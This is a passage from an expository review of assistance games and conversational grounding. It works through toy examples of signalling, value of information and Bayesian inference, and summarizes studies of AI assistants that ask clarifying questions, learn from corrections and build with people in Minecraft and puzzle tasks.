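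That leaves out how players agree on a convention during the task, as the tangram pairs did with their names, because the coordinator settles everything before the task begins. "Thick means two storeys" may be no better than "thin means two storeys", just as "the ice skater" was no better than "the ballerina". But if the director follows one rule and the builder assumes the other, they will build the wrong house even though neither has reasoned badly.

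### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the value of such an arrangement with a two-move game. The human first makes two staples, one of each item, or two paperclips. The robot then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the human knows its value.

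The robot moves last and has nothing more to learn, so it does best to act as if θ were the average of the values it still considers possible. Suppose first that the human acts as if alone, making two staples when θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips when it is above. If the robot sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. A staple is then worth 0.75 on average. Ninety staples would be worth 67.5 on average, while 50 staples and 50 paperclips are always worth 50 together, so the robot makes 90 staples. The pair's 92 staples are worth 92 × 0.75 = 69 on average. The calculation for paperclips is the same, so the average overall is also 69.

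But suppose that θ is 0.49. If the human makes two staples, the two players end up with 92 staples worth 0.51 each, or 46.92 in all. If the human makes one of each, the human's own items are worth 1 instead of 1.02, but the robot responds with 50 of each, and the total is 51. The human gives up 0.02, and the robot's output is worth 4.1 more.

Making one of each is better whenever 51 is more than 92(1 − θ), which means when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, it stops being better above 51/92, or about 0.554. The average total under the new policy has one part for the two outer ranges and one for the middle:

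2 × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>41/92</sup> 92(1 − θ) dθ + 51 × 10/92 ≈ 63.73 + 5.54 ≈ 69.3.

The average rises by less than 0.3 because the human's choice changes for only about 11% of the possible values of θ. The possible gain was also small, since even a robot that could see θ would raise the average only to about 69.28. Three signals are enough here because the robot has only three possible actions.

Many systems learn from demonstrations by assuming that the demonstrator is simply doing the task as well as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example to prove that if a robot responds optimally on that assumption, the human may have a reason to violate it.

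To interpret the human's choice to make one of each correctly, the robot has to know what else the human could have made, how likely each value of θ was, and which values would lead the human to make this choice. The robot can be wrong about which values lead to the choice and still respond well. If it expects the human to act as if alone, it will conclude that θ is exactly 0.5, and it will still make 50 of each. So in this game, the human can start teaching without any prior agreement with the robot.

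Now suppose the human makes two paperclips to ask for staples, and two staples to ask for paperclips. If the robot knows this code, it makes 90 of the right item, and the pair averages 68. If it doesn't, they end up with 92 of the wrong item and average 23. A robot that ignored the human and always made 50 of each would do better, averaging 51.5 with a human who acts as if alone.

The usual code has a natural advantage in this game because the signal for staples is itself two useful staples. If the signal were instead a single tap on the table, which earned no reward itself and could mean "yes" or "stop", the rewards would give the players no reason to expect one meaning over the other.

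### Fixing a human model

Designers can program the assistant but not the person, so in practice they usually assume a model of how the person will behave. They then look for the assistant's best response, which is the policy that earns the most reward when paired with that model.

They can learn the human model from recordings of people or derive it from a formula. A popular formula makes better actions more likely without ruling out mistakes:

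P(*a*) ∝ exp(β · *Q*(*s*, *a*; θ)),

where *Q* is the total reward the human can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. If β is 0, the human acts at random. As β grows, the human chooses the best action more and more reliably. With β at 1, an action worth one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely.

The most helpful value of β for the assistant to assume can be an intermediate one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied β in a simulated navigation task in which a human tried to teach a robot which places were valuable. The robot did best when it expected the human to act well but not perfectly. It learned nothing when it expected random behaviour. It also had trouble when it expected perfect behaviour, because many different goals led to the same perfect route and the human couldn't show it which one was right.

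Even with a fixed human model, the POMDP that remains can be very hard to solve. In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game, a standard learning algorithm produced an assistant that built almost none of the house. An assistant that predicts rewards and human actions and searches ahead did better. Paired with a simulated human, it built 27% of the house and reduced the human's building actions from 200 to 158.

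### A director who ignores what the builder has understood

The 2016 paper shows that some optimal pair of policies depends on the state and the assistant's belief. Lazarski and Fisac likewise write the human's optimal policy as a function of the state, the assistant's belief and θ. Laidlaw and colleagues instead assume "for simplicity" that the human responds only to the state and θ. They cite the 2016 paper as showing that some optimal human policy has this form, but its claim is weaker because the optimal pair also depends on the assistant's belief.

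The two claims are equivalent if the state reveals what the assistant believes, but it often doesn't. Suppose a thick block is in the corner of the block house. If the director put it there to signal two storeys, the builder is now fairly sure of the height. If the builder put it there as a guess, the builder may have no idea. A good director would continue building in the first case and give another clue in the second. A director who looks only at the blocks and the plan would act the same way in both cases.

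Such a director can still correct mistakes. When Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant built the walls too high, the human could see the extra blocks and break them. But this director can't act on a misunderstanding before it shows in what the assistant builds. A real director in a building experiment might say "the door goes on the left, remember" because the builder had looked unsure a minute earlier.

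*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) also has a human policy that depends only on the goal and the state. This limits the model less, because the human either does nothing or communicates the entire reward function in a single turn, so there is never a partly understood message to follow up.

Malik and colleagues' cooking game gives some idea of how much worse the pair does when the human ignores the robot. A sandwich takes one portion of meat and two of bread, and tomato soup takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. A human who ignores the robot may start a soup with any of the three ingredients, so the robot can't tell which dish to make if the human starts with meat or bread. In the optimal solution, the human starts with tomatoes for soup and does nothing for a sandwich. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but the robot knows that a human who wanted soup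 would have used that turn to add tomatoes. In games with simulated humans, three ingredients and varying numbers of recipes, the optimal pair always made the right dish, while the pair whose human ignored the robot failed up to half the time.

Lazarski and Fisac found a case in which the human has no way to correct the robot. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will place one more. The goal is either a tall shape, which needs one block on top and one at the side, in either order, or a wide shape, which needs both at the side. The robot initially gives the wide shape a probability of 0.2 and assumes that the human acts as if alone.

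The human wants the wide shape and puts a block at the side. According to the robot's human model, someone who wants the wide shape always does this, and someone who wants the tall one does it half the time. The probability of the wide shape therefore rises to

(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3.

The robot still assigns the tall shape a higher probability, so it completes that shape by putting the last block on top. If the human had started on top, the robot would have put its block at the side, also completing the tall shape. The robot completes the tall shape after either first move whenever its initial probability for the wide shape is below 1/3, no matter how rational it assumes the human is.

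Lazarski and Fisac solve this with a robot that expects the human to consider how a robot will interpret each move. They assume the human allows for occasional mistakes by the robot. Someone who wants the tall shape then does better to start on top, which leaves the robot in no doubt, while someone who wants the wide shape has to start at the side to have any chance of getting it. The robot can therefore take a block at the side to mean the wide shape, whatever it believed beforehand. The human gives up nothing by signalling this way, because the order doesn't matter for the tall shape.

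This robot reasons about a human who reasons about a robot that reasons about a human. These are a few steps in the "I know that you know" series that Clark and Marshall described. Lazarski and Fisac prove that these steps are enough for the two players to play optimally in games where every goal has its own signal and signaling doesn't lower the reward.

The human has to know the code, however. Suppose that the tall shape is again four times as likely, and that the human, giving no thought to the robot, starts the tall shape at the side half the time. The new robot would take that to mean the wide shape and build the wrong thing in 40% of games. The robot that nobody can steer always builds the tall shape, so it is wrong in only 20%. Lazarski and Fisac argue that their kind of robot gives people more control even if it is wrong about how they behave. More control is a good reason to prefer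 their robot for someone who will use it often enough to learn the code, but a weaker reason for someone using it for the first time.

### What the players share from the start

The meaning of actions is the most demanding thing for the players to share, but they also rely on other shared information, such as the prior, the probabilities in *P*<sub>0</sub>. In an earlier example, a builder who thought one and two storeys equally likely saw thick blocks and raised the probability of two storeys to 0.8. If the builder had privately started at 0.1, the same blocks would have raised it only to about 0.31. A director who assumed the builder had started at 0.5 would think the builder had understood, when the builder still expected a single storey.

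The players also share the set of possible goals. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the strength of the evidence, so a goal that starts with zero probability can never gain any. If the builder has ruled out a round house, it will never infer that the director wants one, however many curved blocks the director provides.

Both players see the whole state. *NOPA* (2023), a paper on a helper for household tasks, notes that this assumption is common in work on assistance with unknown goals, and Fern and colleagues say they adopted it for simplicity. The assumption fits the Lego pairs whose directors could see the blocks, but not the pairs separated by a barrier. It is also stronger than having an open view of the table, because players in the model never look away or miss a move.

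Finally, the human knows θ, and θ doesn't change. This makes the director's early moves reliable evidence about the finished house, but it excludes a director who realizes where the door should go only after seeing it in the wrong place. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, says in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that the human knows the payoff in "the basic version" of the game, and lists extensions for people who are unsure of their own preferences.

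| What the model takes as shared | At the block table | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The prior | Both know how likely each plan was at the start | The director misjudges what the builder now believes |
| The set of goals | Both have the same list of possible plans | The builder can't recognize a plan that isn't on the list |
| The reading of actions | Both know which moves the director would make under each plan | The builder draws the wrong conclusion from a move that the director chose with care |
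| A visible state | Both see every block and every move | Each has to guess what the other has seen |
| A fixed goal that the human knows | The director has a finished plan and keeps to it | Early moves mislead the builder about what the director will want later |

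## Which parts of grounding does an optimal assistant work out for itself?

Once the players share all of this, much of what people do to establish common ground follows from the reward alone. Nobody has to program the assistant to ask questions or learn from corrections, because it will do either whenever it expects that to raise the reward. The human has the same reason to teach. This is the best argument for the formalism, and we can check much of it with simple arithmetic.

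### A question about the roof

Suppose the house needs only a roof. The builder believes the right roof is a gable with probability 0.7 and flat with probability 0.3. Building the right roof earns 10 points and building the wrong one earns none. Asking a question subtracts 2 points, which accounts for the effort of asking and answering.

A builder who acts at once should put up a gable, which earns 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. A builder who asks first always gets the roof right and earns 10 − 2 = 8, so asking is better.

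The value of information is the difference between what an agent can expect to earn after learning something and what it can expect by acting now:

Σ<sub>o</sub> P(*o*) · max<sub>a</sub> E[*R*(*a*) | *o*] − max<sub>a</sub> E[*R*(*a*)],

where *o* is a possible answer, *a* an action and *R* the reward. Here it is 10 − 7 = 3, which is more than the question costs.

Now suppose the director can have a wrong roof replaced at a cost of 3. Acting at once earns

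0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − 3) = 9.1,

while asking still earns 8. A correction tells the builder as much as an answer would, but the builder needs one only 30% of the time. So the builder should put up the gable and see what the director does, much like the Minecraft players who placed a block and typed "like that?" The Minecraft assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained also learned from corrections without a rule telling it to. If the builder has to glue the roof on, and replacing it costs 8, acting earns only 7.6 and asking is best again.

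But asking beats guessing only if the answer is reliable enough. If one answer in ten is wrong or misheard, a builder who asks and can't fix the roof afterwards gets the roof right 90% of the time. That earns 9 − 2 = 7 on average, no more than guessing.

The answer must also be able to change what the builder does. Say the director is equally likely to want a red or a brown chimney, but the box contains only red chimney pieces. Asking about the chimney would remove more uncertainty than asking about the roof (1 bit against 0.88), but it would be useless, because the builder will use a red piece whatever the director says.

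People's choices partly follow this logic. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 125 people to imagine situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks what drinks there are. Participants could list everything, list only the kind of drink the customer probably wanted, or ask what the customer wanted. They asked more often when they had no idea what the customer wanted than when they were nearly sure, but only if the full list was long.

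In a second experiment, about 120 people rated how likely they would be to ask before carrying out a request, such as getting a pot from a cabinet. Having two cabinets instead of one raised the rating by about 20 points out of 100. A third cabinet made no detectable difference, although it raises the chance of opening a wrong one from a half to two-thirds. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that people first decide whether they know enough to act, using a rough threshold, and only then compare actions. Ratings rose by only about 4 points when the possible mistake was more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. The scenes were imagined, however, and people might be more careful if they faced real consequences.

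### The grounding criterion as a number

The roof examples follow one rule. Let *p* be the probability of the likeliest roof, *L* the loss from getting it wrong, and *c* the cost of a question that settles the matter. Asking is better when (1 − *p*) × *L* is greater than *c*, or in other words when

*p* < 1 − *c*/*L*.

If building the wrong roof means a loss of 10 and asking means a loss of 2, the builder should ask until it is 80% sure. If a correction limits the loss from a wrong roof to 3, the threshold falls to one-third. The more likely of two roofs always has a probability of at least one-half, so the builder then never needs to ask.

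This closely resembles the grounding criterion, and researchers noticed the resemblance long before anyone defined assistance games. *Uncertainty, Utility, and Misunderstanding* (Paek and Horvitz, 1999) describes the Bayesian Receptionist, a spoken dialogue system that handled requests at Microsoft's front desks. The system estimated the probability of each goal a visitor might have. If the probability of the most likely goal fell below a threshold based on benefits and drawbacks, the system asked the visitor to confirm that goal or provide more information. It could also use the value of information to choose what to ask about. *Grounding Criterion* (Horvitz and Paek, 2000) presents the approach as an explicit method for determining the criterion.

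The formal model exactly matches grounding when a single agent is deciding whether it knows the goal well enough to go on. Its formula explains why a director needs to be more certain before gluing a block than before putting it down loose.

The Receptionist also modeled the chance that it had misheard. Its designers used Clark's four levels, from attending to a speaker up to taking up a proposal, and assigned probabilities to failure at the lower levels too. If the system recognized only the word "shuttle", it could say "I'm sorry, shuttle? Can you repeat that?" This kind of repair is unnecessary in a standard assistance game, because both players see every move perfectly.

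Clark and Brennan require the partners to believe *mutually* that they have understood well enough, whereas the 80% is the builder's own confidence about the roof, so the match is only an analogy in this respect. The builder can reach 80% without the director noticing, and asking good questions doesn't necessarily make the director aware of it. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey point out in *Here's What I've Learned* that the questions from which a robot learns most can seem arbitrary and misleading to the person answering them.

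The principle of least collaborative effort also partly matches what an optimal assistant does. Because the players share one reward, the builder has to weigh the director's effort in answering as if it were its own. But Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs say that partners minimize the work of reaching an understanding they both accept, while an optimal assistant may settle for less understanding to save work. If a question lowers the shared reward by 3.5 instead of 2, the confidence threshold for building without asking falls from 80% to 65%, and a builder who is 70% sure stops asking and gets three roofs in ten wrong.

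When a barrier made checking harder, the Lego pairs took longer instead of accepting more mistakes. An assistance game can reproduce that result if the penalty for mistakes is large enough, but choosing the penalty after seeing the result would explain very little.

### REVOIR

A request to an AI assistant in ordinary language can have too many possible meanings to list, unlike a choice between a gabled and a flat roof. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, September 2026) applies the same calculation to these requests, using a method called REVOIR.

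In a conversational assistance game, the players take turns, and the state includes the conversation so far. Messages, including requests, questions, answers and corrections, count as moves. The goal parameter θ describes in words what the user wants. When the conversation ends, the players receive the reward for reaching the goal, minus a penalty for the messages they sent.

Take the question "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" The answer is Edmund Gwenn for the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough for the 1994 remake. REVOIR handles such a question as follows:

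1. A language model writes down five things the user might mean.
2. It scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and these serve as its belief.
3. The model drafts an answer and estimates how well it would serve a user with each of the five meanings. The weighted average, less costs, is the value of acting. If the user can correct the answer, REVOIR adds what it expects to gain from a correction.
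4. The model proposes five questions. For each, it imagines how a user with each meaning would reply, revises the weights, and estimates how good its next answer would be. The average, less the cost of the messages, is the value of asking.
5. REVOIR asks the best question if that is worth more than acting, and otherwise gives its answer.

REVOIR lets users set a limit on how many words they read and write in each message, and it deducts points for messages that exceed it. It has no penalty for the model's own computation, so in practice it saves the user's effort rather than the joint effort.

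Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 ambiguous questions. A second language model played the user and scored the answers from 0 to 1. The table gives results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. ReAct is a common way of prompting a model to reason step by step before it acts.

| Method | Questions if the answer is final | Score | Questions + corrections if the user can correct | Score |
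|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.9 | 0.54 | 1.0 + 1.3 | 0.56 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.6 | 0.55 | 2.6 + 1.3 | 0.56 |
| REVOIR changed to seek the most information, largest budget | 9.1 | 0.54 | 8.5 + 1.7 | 0.56 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.54 | 4.5 + 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Answering directly | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |

The methods that ask questions all score about the same, and even a model given the right answer to rephrase scored only 0.62. So REVOIR's advantage here is mostly that it bothers the user less. The version that seeks information for its own sake keeps asking about things like the chimney. The best score with final answers, 0.56, came from running ReAct 20 times and taking a vote, but this used more than three times as much text as REVOIR at its largest budget.

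Like the builder with the replaceable roof, REVOIR asked fewer questions when the user could correct its answers, about half as many. At every budget except the smallest, it also needed fewer questions and corrections combined. ReAct asked more questions when the user could correct its answers.

More reasoning didn't produce this behaviour. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the low setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers didn't steadily improve. They conclude that the model used the extra reasoning to try to improve its answer, not to check its understanding of the question. All the models in these tests were small or old by late 2026, so the strongest systems may behave differently.

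An assistant can also avoid asking by answering every interpretation of the question. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did this with the Santa question, listing actors from several versions of the film. With some reasoning switched on, its direct answers scored higher than all the methods that asked questions, because the scoring didn't penalize length. A user who has to read the whole list might rate it lower.

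### Cooking for someone with preferences

The second test, ADAPT, involves planning meals in a simulated kitchen for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, and measured the share of preferences that the result satisfied. These are the figures for users whose preferences the systems had not seen before:

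| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 29% | 0 |
| ReAct | 37% | 2.4 |
| Model trained to ask | 43% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 51% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR without examples of other users | 50% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples of other users | 56% | 2.0 |
| Knows the preferences | 66% | 0 |

REVOIR did as well as the system that always asks, or better, with about a tenth of the questions. The value-of-information rule doesn't fully explain this result, because knowing when to ask doesn't help much if the assistant represents what it has learned poorly. These results come from a version that keeps a separate probability for each preference. Another version uses the same rule but weighs complete sets of preferences against each other. Without examples, it satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, no more than ReAct.

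REVOIR also stopped after about two questions, even though asking carried almost no penalty in this test and it had more to learn. This may be because it looks only one question ahead. It can miss a question whose main benefit is to make the next one useful.

### Simulated and real users

In both tests a language model played the user. To check the simulation for CondAmbigQA, nine people read recorded conversations and said whether the last answer would have satisfied them. Their verdicts matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases, but in only 8 of the 18 where the simulated user rejected the answer. They would apparently have accepted many of those answers, sometimes without noticing that the answer didn't fit the meaning they had been assigned. REVOIR relies on users' corrections, and users can correct only the mistakes they notice.

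In another check, the simulated user sometimes gave replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR handled these replies well, but nobody has yet reported results with real users.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) did test a related idea on people in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They hid details from descriptions of photographs and trained a small language model to recover them by questioning a simulated user. The only reward was the share of hidden details in its final description. Then 76 people each saw a series of photographs, wrote a request for a matching image, and answered the assistant's questions for as long as they liked.

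Over 456 rounds, people answered an average of 2.8 questions per round from the trained assistant and 4.9 from the untrained one. The trained assistant's images were closer to the photographs, and its rounds took 440 seconds instead of 534. People read and wrote more with the trained assistant, because its questions and their answers were longer. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the pairs changed speakers less often but put more work into each message.

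This is good evidence that an assistant can learn which questions to ask from a reward for the result, but weaker evidence that it can learn when to stop. In the study with people, the assistant always had another question ready, and the person decided when to end. In simulations where the trained assistants could decide when to stop, they stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the hidden details than when they had to ask one question per detail.

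### Reading words and actions together

Often the assistant can work out what an unclear instruction means without asking. Suppose the director says "pass me the red one" while reaching towards the roof. The next piece could be a red chimney, a red door or a blue weathervane, and the builder starts out thinking them equally likely. The builder can apply Bayes' rule to both kinds of evidence at once by multiplying their probabilities:

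| Next piece | Probability of these words | Probability of this reach | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red chimney | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| Red door | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Blue weathervane | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

From the words or the reach alone, the builder would give the chimney a probability of only about 0.47.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant called CLIPS that reasons this way. CLIPS models the human as someone who has a goal, plans what both partners should do to reach it, and sometimes mentions a few steps of that plan aloud. For each possible goal, CLIPS works out such a plan and calculates how well it predicts the human's actions, and a language model estimates how likely the human's words would be under that plan.

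CLIPS leaves its own actions out of the evidence. If it included them, then after standing still it could conclude that standing still was part of the human's plan, and therefore that the human wanted something that required no help.

In the main test, a human and a robot move through a maze to reach one of four gems, which may be behind locked doors. If the human asks for a red key and there are three, CLIPS picks the one that suits the human's apparent destination. If the human asks for one red key but will need two, CLIPS fetches both. In a household simulation, the human sets out three plates and asks for "the forks and knives", and CLIPS has to infer that this means three of each.

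Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed 100 people problems from the maze and asked which gem the human wanted and how the robot should help. CLIPS's answers correlated with people's average ratings at 0.93 for the goal and 0.96 for the help. The correlations were 0.74 and 0.83 for a version that used only words, and 0.15 and 0.45 for one that used only actions. CLIPS's answers were also closer to the average ratings than the typical participant's were.

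These results show that CLIPS interprets short instructions much as people do, at least in small puzzles designed to contain ambiguities. Partners rely on this kind of interpretation when they save effort with an expression like "the long one". But part of the success comes from the assumption, which the designers built into the human model, that people mention useful steps of a joint plan. CLIPS also can't ask for clarification when an instruction remains ambiguous. At best it can choose an action that suits several goals. For example, when the human asked it to unlock a red door and there were two, CLIPS chose the one that led to both of the likely gems.

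### Choosing an action for how it will be read

CLIPS assumes the human speaks to be understood. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) shows how a human's actions can become informative without this assumption. In its model, the human is pedagogic and chooses actions partly for what the robot will learn from them. The robot is pragmatic and interprets each action as chosen in this way.

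They start from the standard formula for a person who usually, but not always, chooses the best action, and add the robot's belief *b*:

P(*a*<sup>H</sup>) ∝ exp(β · *Q*(*s*, *b*, *a*<sup>H</sup>, *a*<sup>R</sup>; θ)).

*Q* is the reward the team can expect from here on. An action that corrects the robot's belief has a higher *Q* because the robot will help more afterwards. The human won't teach the robot if knowing more wouldn't change what it does.

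The value of an action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on which actions the human finds valuable. Because of this circularity, Fisac and colleagues look for a rule for acting and a rule for interpreting that are consistent with each other. They do this at every step, working backwards from the end of the game.

In their example, as in Malik and colleagues' cooking game, the human signals by waiting. The human wants soup but the robot believes the goal is salad, so the human holds off on adding spinach. A pragmatic robot infers from the delay that the goal is soup and switches to it. A robot that assumes the human is acting as if the robot already knew the recipe sees the same moves but makes the wrong meal.

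With four possible recipes and a human who made few mistakes, the pragmatic robot and pedagogic human cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for the pair without this reasoning. With a very erratic human, the figures were 29% and 24%, because the robot can infer little from a pause that could easily be an accident. The humans in these tests were all simulated and followed the same rule that the robot used to interpret them.

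The model also relies on the human having a good idea of what the robot believes. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that a person can't see the robot's belief, but they assume that people can work it out or infer it from the robot's behaviour. They treat any errors as random noise in the human's choices, which doesn't describe a director who is consistently wrong about what the builder has understood.

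The reasoning also doesn't always lead to a single code. In another example from Fisac and colleagues, the human presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing the blue button for the red object works just as well as pressing it for the blue one, if both players expect it. People tend to settle on the obvious code of matching colours, and Fisac and colleagues think robots will need to take this into account.

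## What happens when people build with machines?

Most of the humans in those tests were simulated, and real people have habits that no designer specified. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the formalism most directly, because they trained a Minecraft assistant by approximately solving an assistance game and then let people build with it.

### Guessing the house

Laidlaw and colleagues think the standard learning algorithm they tried first failed because an untrained assistant puts most of its blocks in the wrong place. Early in training, the clearest signal was that building lost points, so the assistant learned to leave the blocks alone.

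Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The search has to know where each move leads and what it is worth. The rules of chess settle both, but in an assistance game the next state depends partly on the human, and the reward depends on a plan the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero therefore learns to predict what is missing. From the history of the game so far, its network estimates:

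- which type of block, if any, belongs at each location in the finished house;
- what the human will do next;
- which of the assistant's own actions look promising;
- how much reward is still to come.

Before acting, the assistant simulates many possible continuations. At each step, it picks an action for itself, draws a human action from its predictions, and computes the resulting arrangement of blocks. It scores the step by averaging over the houses it considers possible, then continues from there. It prefers actions with the best simulated results, and during training the network learns to make the same choices directly.

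The search mattered only for training. Once trained, the assistant helped a simulated human just as much without searching before each move. But a version that saw only the current state of the game, and not its history, contributed nothing useful. This fits the theory, because the assistant can learn things from watching the human place the blocks that it can't learn from the blocks alone.

### How one broken block corrects a whole row

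Suppose the assistant has added a fourth row to a wall, believing with probability 0.7 that the row belongs there. The human breaks one of its blocks. Say that people do this on a given turn 20% of the time if the row is wrong, and 1% of the time, by accident, if it is right. The probability that the row is wrong then rises from 0.3 to

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.01) ≈ 0.9.

Removing a wrong block earns a point and removing a right one loses a point. Removing each of the other blocks in the row therefore earns about 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points on average, so the assistant removes them.

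AssistanceZero doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly. It predicts each location separately and makes no prediction about the height of the wall as such. A correction at one location presumably changes its predictions for the neighbouring ones because the walls in its training houses usually had level tops. If so, a human who wanted battlements might have to correct it more than once.

The scoring also makes guessing low-risk. Placing a wrong block loses a point, but whoever removes it gains the point back, so the pair loses only time and effort.

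### Which human to train with

To train the assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a human model that behaved like real people. They recorded 18 building sessions with five people. In nine sessions the person worked alone, and in the other nine an experienced player helped without seeing the plan. The researchers then compared eight human models of three kinds:

| Human model | Share of the house finished alone in 5 minutes |
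|---|---|
| Trained only to earn reward | 96–97% |
| Trained to imitate the recordings | 13–18% |
| Imitation combined with search | 40–44% |
| Real people | 42% |

The models that only maximized reward built far too fast and predicted people's actions poorly. The imitation models predicted individual actions well, but their small errors added up until they fell behind. Adding search to imitation brought the pace close to that of real people, and Laidlaw and colleagues chose one of these models for training the final assistant. Assistants trained with the reward-only models were the least helpful when paired with other human models. This is a practical reason not to assume that people are nearly rational just because the mathematics is easier.

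The recordings are also relevant to the simplifying assumption that the human responds only to the blocks and the plan. Imitation models predicted people's actions better when the models could remember the earlier part of the session. Memory improved predictions at least as much for people building alone, so the improvement may mostly come from capturing differences in skill and habit, rather than from people keeping track of what their assistant has understood.

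### Sixteen people and a blueprint

In the human study, 16 participants each received a different house that the assistant had not seen in training. After a practice round, each participant built that house four more times, in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate human helpers, and with an experienced human player. The researchers didn't tell participants anything about their partners.

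Participants rated helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the imitation-trained assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several said that AssistanceZero removed multiple wrong blocks after they had broken only one or two.

Sixteen people are enough to show a difference as large as 1.7 versus 3.1. But the imitation-trained assistant was a weak baseline, because apart from its training in predicting simulated builders, it had only nine sessions of a human helper to learn from. The study shows that solving the game makes better use of a small amount of human data, but not how AssistanceZero would compare with an assistant that had imitated thousands of skilled helpers.

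This test allowed very little grounding. The players could move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, but they could not send messages to ask a question, propose a name or say "the other corner". An assistant that was unsure about the door could only build something and see what happened.

Participants also had little to work out. They didn't have to decide what they wanted, a translucent blueprint could show them where the blocks belonged, and by the last round they were building the same house for the fifth time. Each participant built only one house with each partner, so pairs didn't have the series of new targets over which the tangram pairs developed conventions. A participant who didn't know what the assistant had understood could keep building and break whatever was wrong.

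### A puzzle with a partner who can talk

Language models can ask, confirm and repair in words, but nobody derived their behaviour from an assistance game. Poelitz and colleagues tested whether GPT-4.1 establishes common ground the way people do. Each of their 40 participants solved a series of puzzles with the model by text chat. GPT-4.1 is well behind the best systems of late 2026.

The director saw a target made of four patterned pieces, and the builder had to pick these out of 24, many of them similar, and arrange them to match. The person was the director in half of the pairs and the builder in the rest. Half of the directors received a picture of the builder's board whenever the builder sent a message, while the others had only the chat. After a practice puzzle, each pair did four more. The same four pieces came back each time in a new arrangement, so the pair could reuse a name that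 had worked for a piece.

As expected, pairs solved significantly more puzzles when the director could see the board. In Clark and Krych's Lego study, when a barrier hid the blocks from the director, pairs used twice as many words and made hardly any more mistakes. The pairs with GPT-4.1 unexpectedly used about as many words without the view as with it, and they left mistakes uncorrected. They also made fewer clarification requests and repairs without the view, even though they needed them more.

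The pairs also didn't get better at the puzzles over the four trials. Human directors who could see the board used fewer words as they went on, much like the directors in the tangram and tower experiments. GPT-4.1 as a director used fewer words only when it couldn't see the board, and Poelitz and colleagues attribute this to a lack of grounding, in which the model did less to clarify. A falling word count is therefore poor evidence of common ground by itself. It was better evidence in the tangram experiment because nearly every card still ended up in the right place.

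The partners' vocabularies didn't converge in the usual way either. People would shorten a description to "the checkerboard" once it was clear which piece they meant, but GPT-4.1 kept repeating "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern". The model's messages included most of the phrases people used for the pieces, but people didn't use most of the model's phrases, and pairs shared fewer phrases as the trials went on.

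People did adopt one convention from the machine. As a builder, GPT-4.1 moved the pieces with code that gave each one a number. The model mentioned these numbers in its replies, and some directors who had begun with descriptions like "the spiral" started to write instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". This resembles a conceptual pact, but the model had the numbers in front of it, while the person had to remember them or scroll back. The model also kept giving full descriptions next to the numbers, so the person had just as much to read.

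Repairs often failed to last. One director told the model to place a cream piece with horizontal lines and then rotate it by 90 degrees. When the piece came up again in the next puzzle, the model placed it the original way, and the director had to ask for the rotation again. In another pair, a human builder who couldn't show the board asked "is that right?" GPT-4.1 answered that it couldn't see the builder's progress and went on to the next step. In Clark and Schaefer's terms, it responded to a request for acceptance with a new presentation. A human director could have asked what the board looked like.

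The study had ten people in each combination of role and view, so it could have missed a modest improvement over four puzzles. Another language model sorted the messages into clarifications, repairs and acceptances. The difference in success between the two views doesn't depend on that sorting, because the researchers measured success by comparing the finished puzzle with the target.

### Does the builder know that it is unsure?

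The builder may have failed to ask because it didn't detect its own uncertainty, or it may have detected it and still not asked. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, used recordings from the same puzzles to distinguish between these possibilities. For each instruction, they separately prompted the model to estimate how likely each available piece was to be the intended one.

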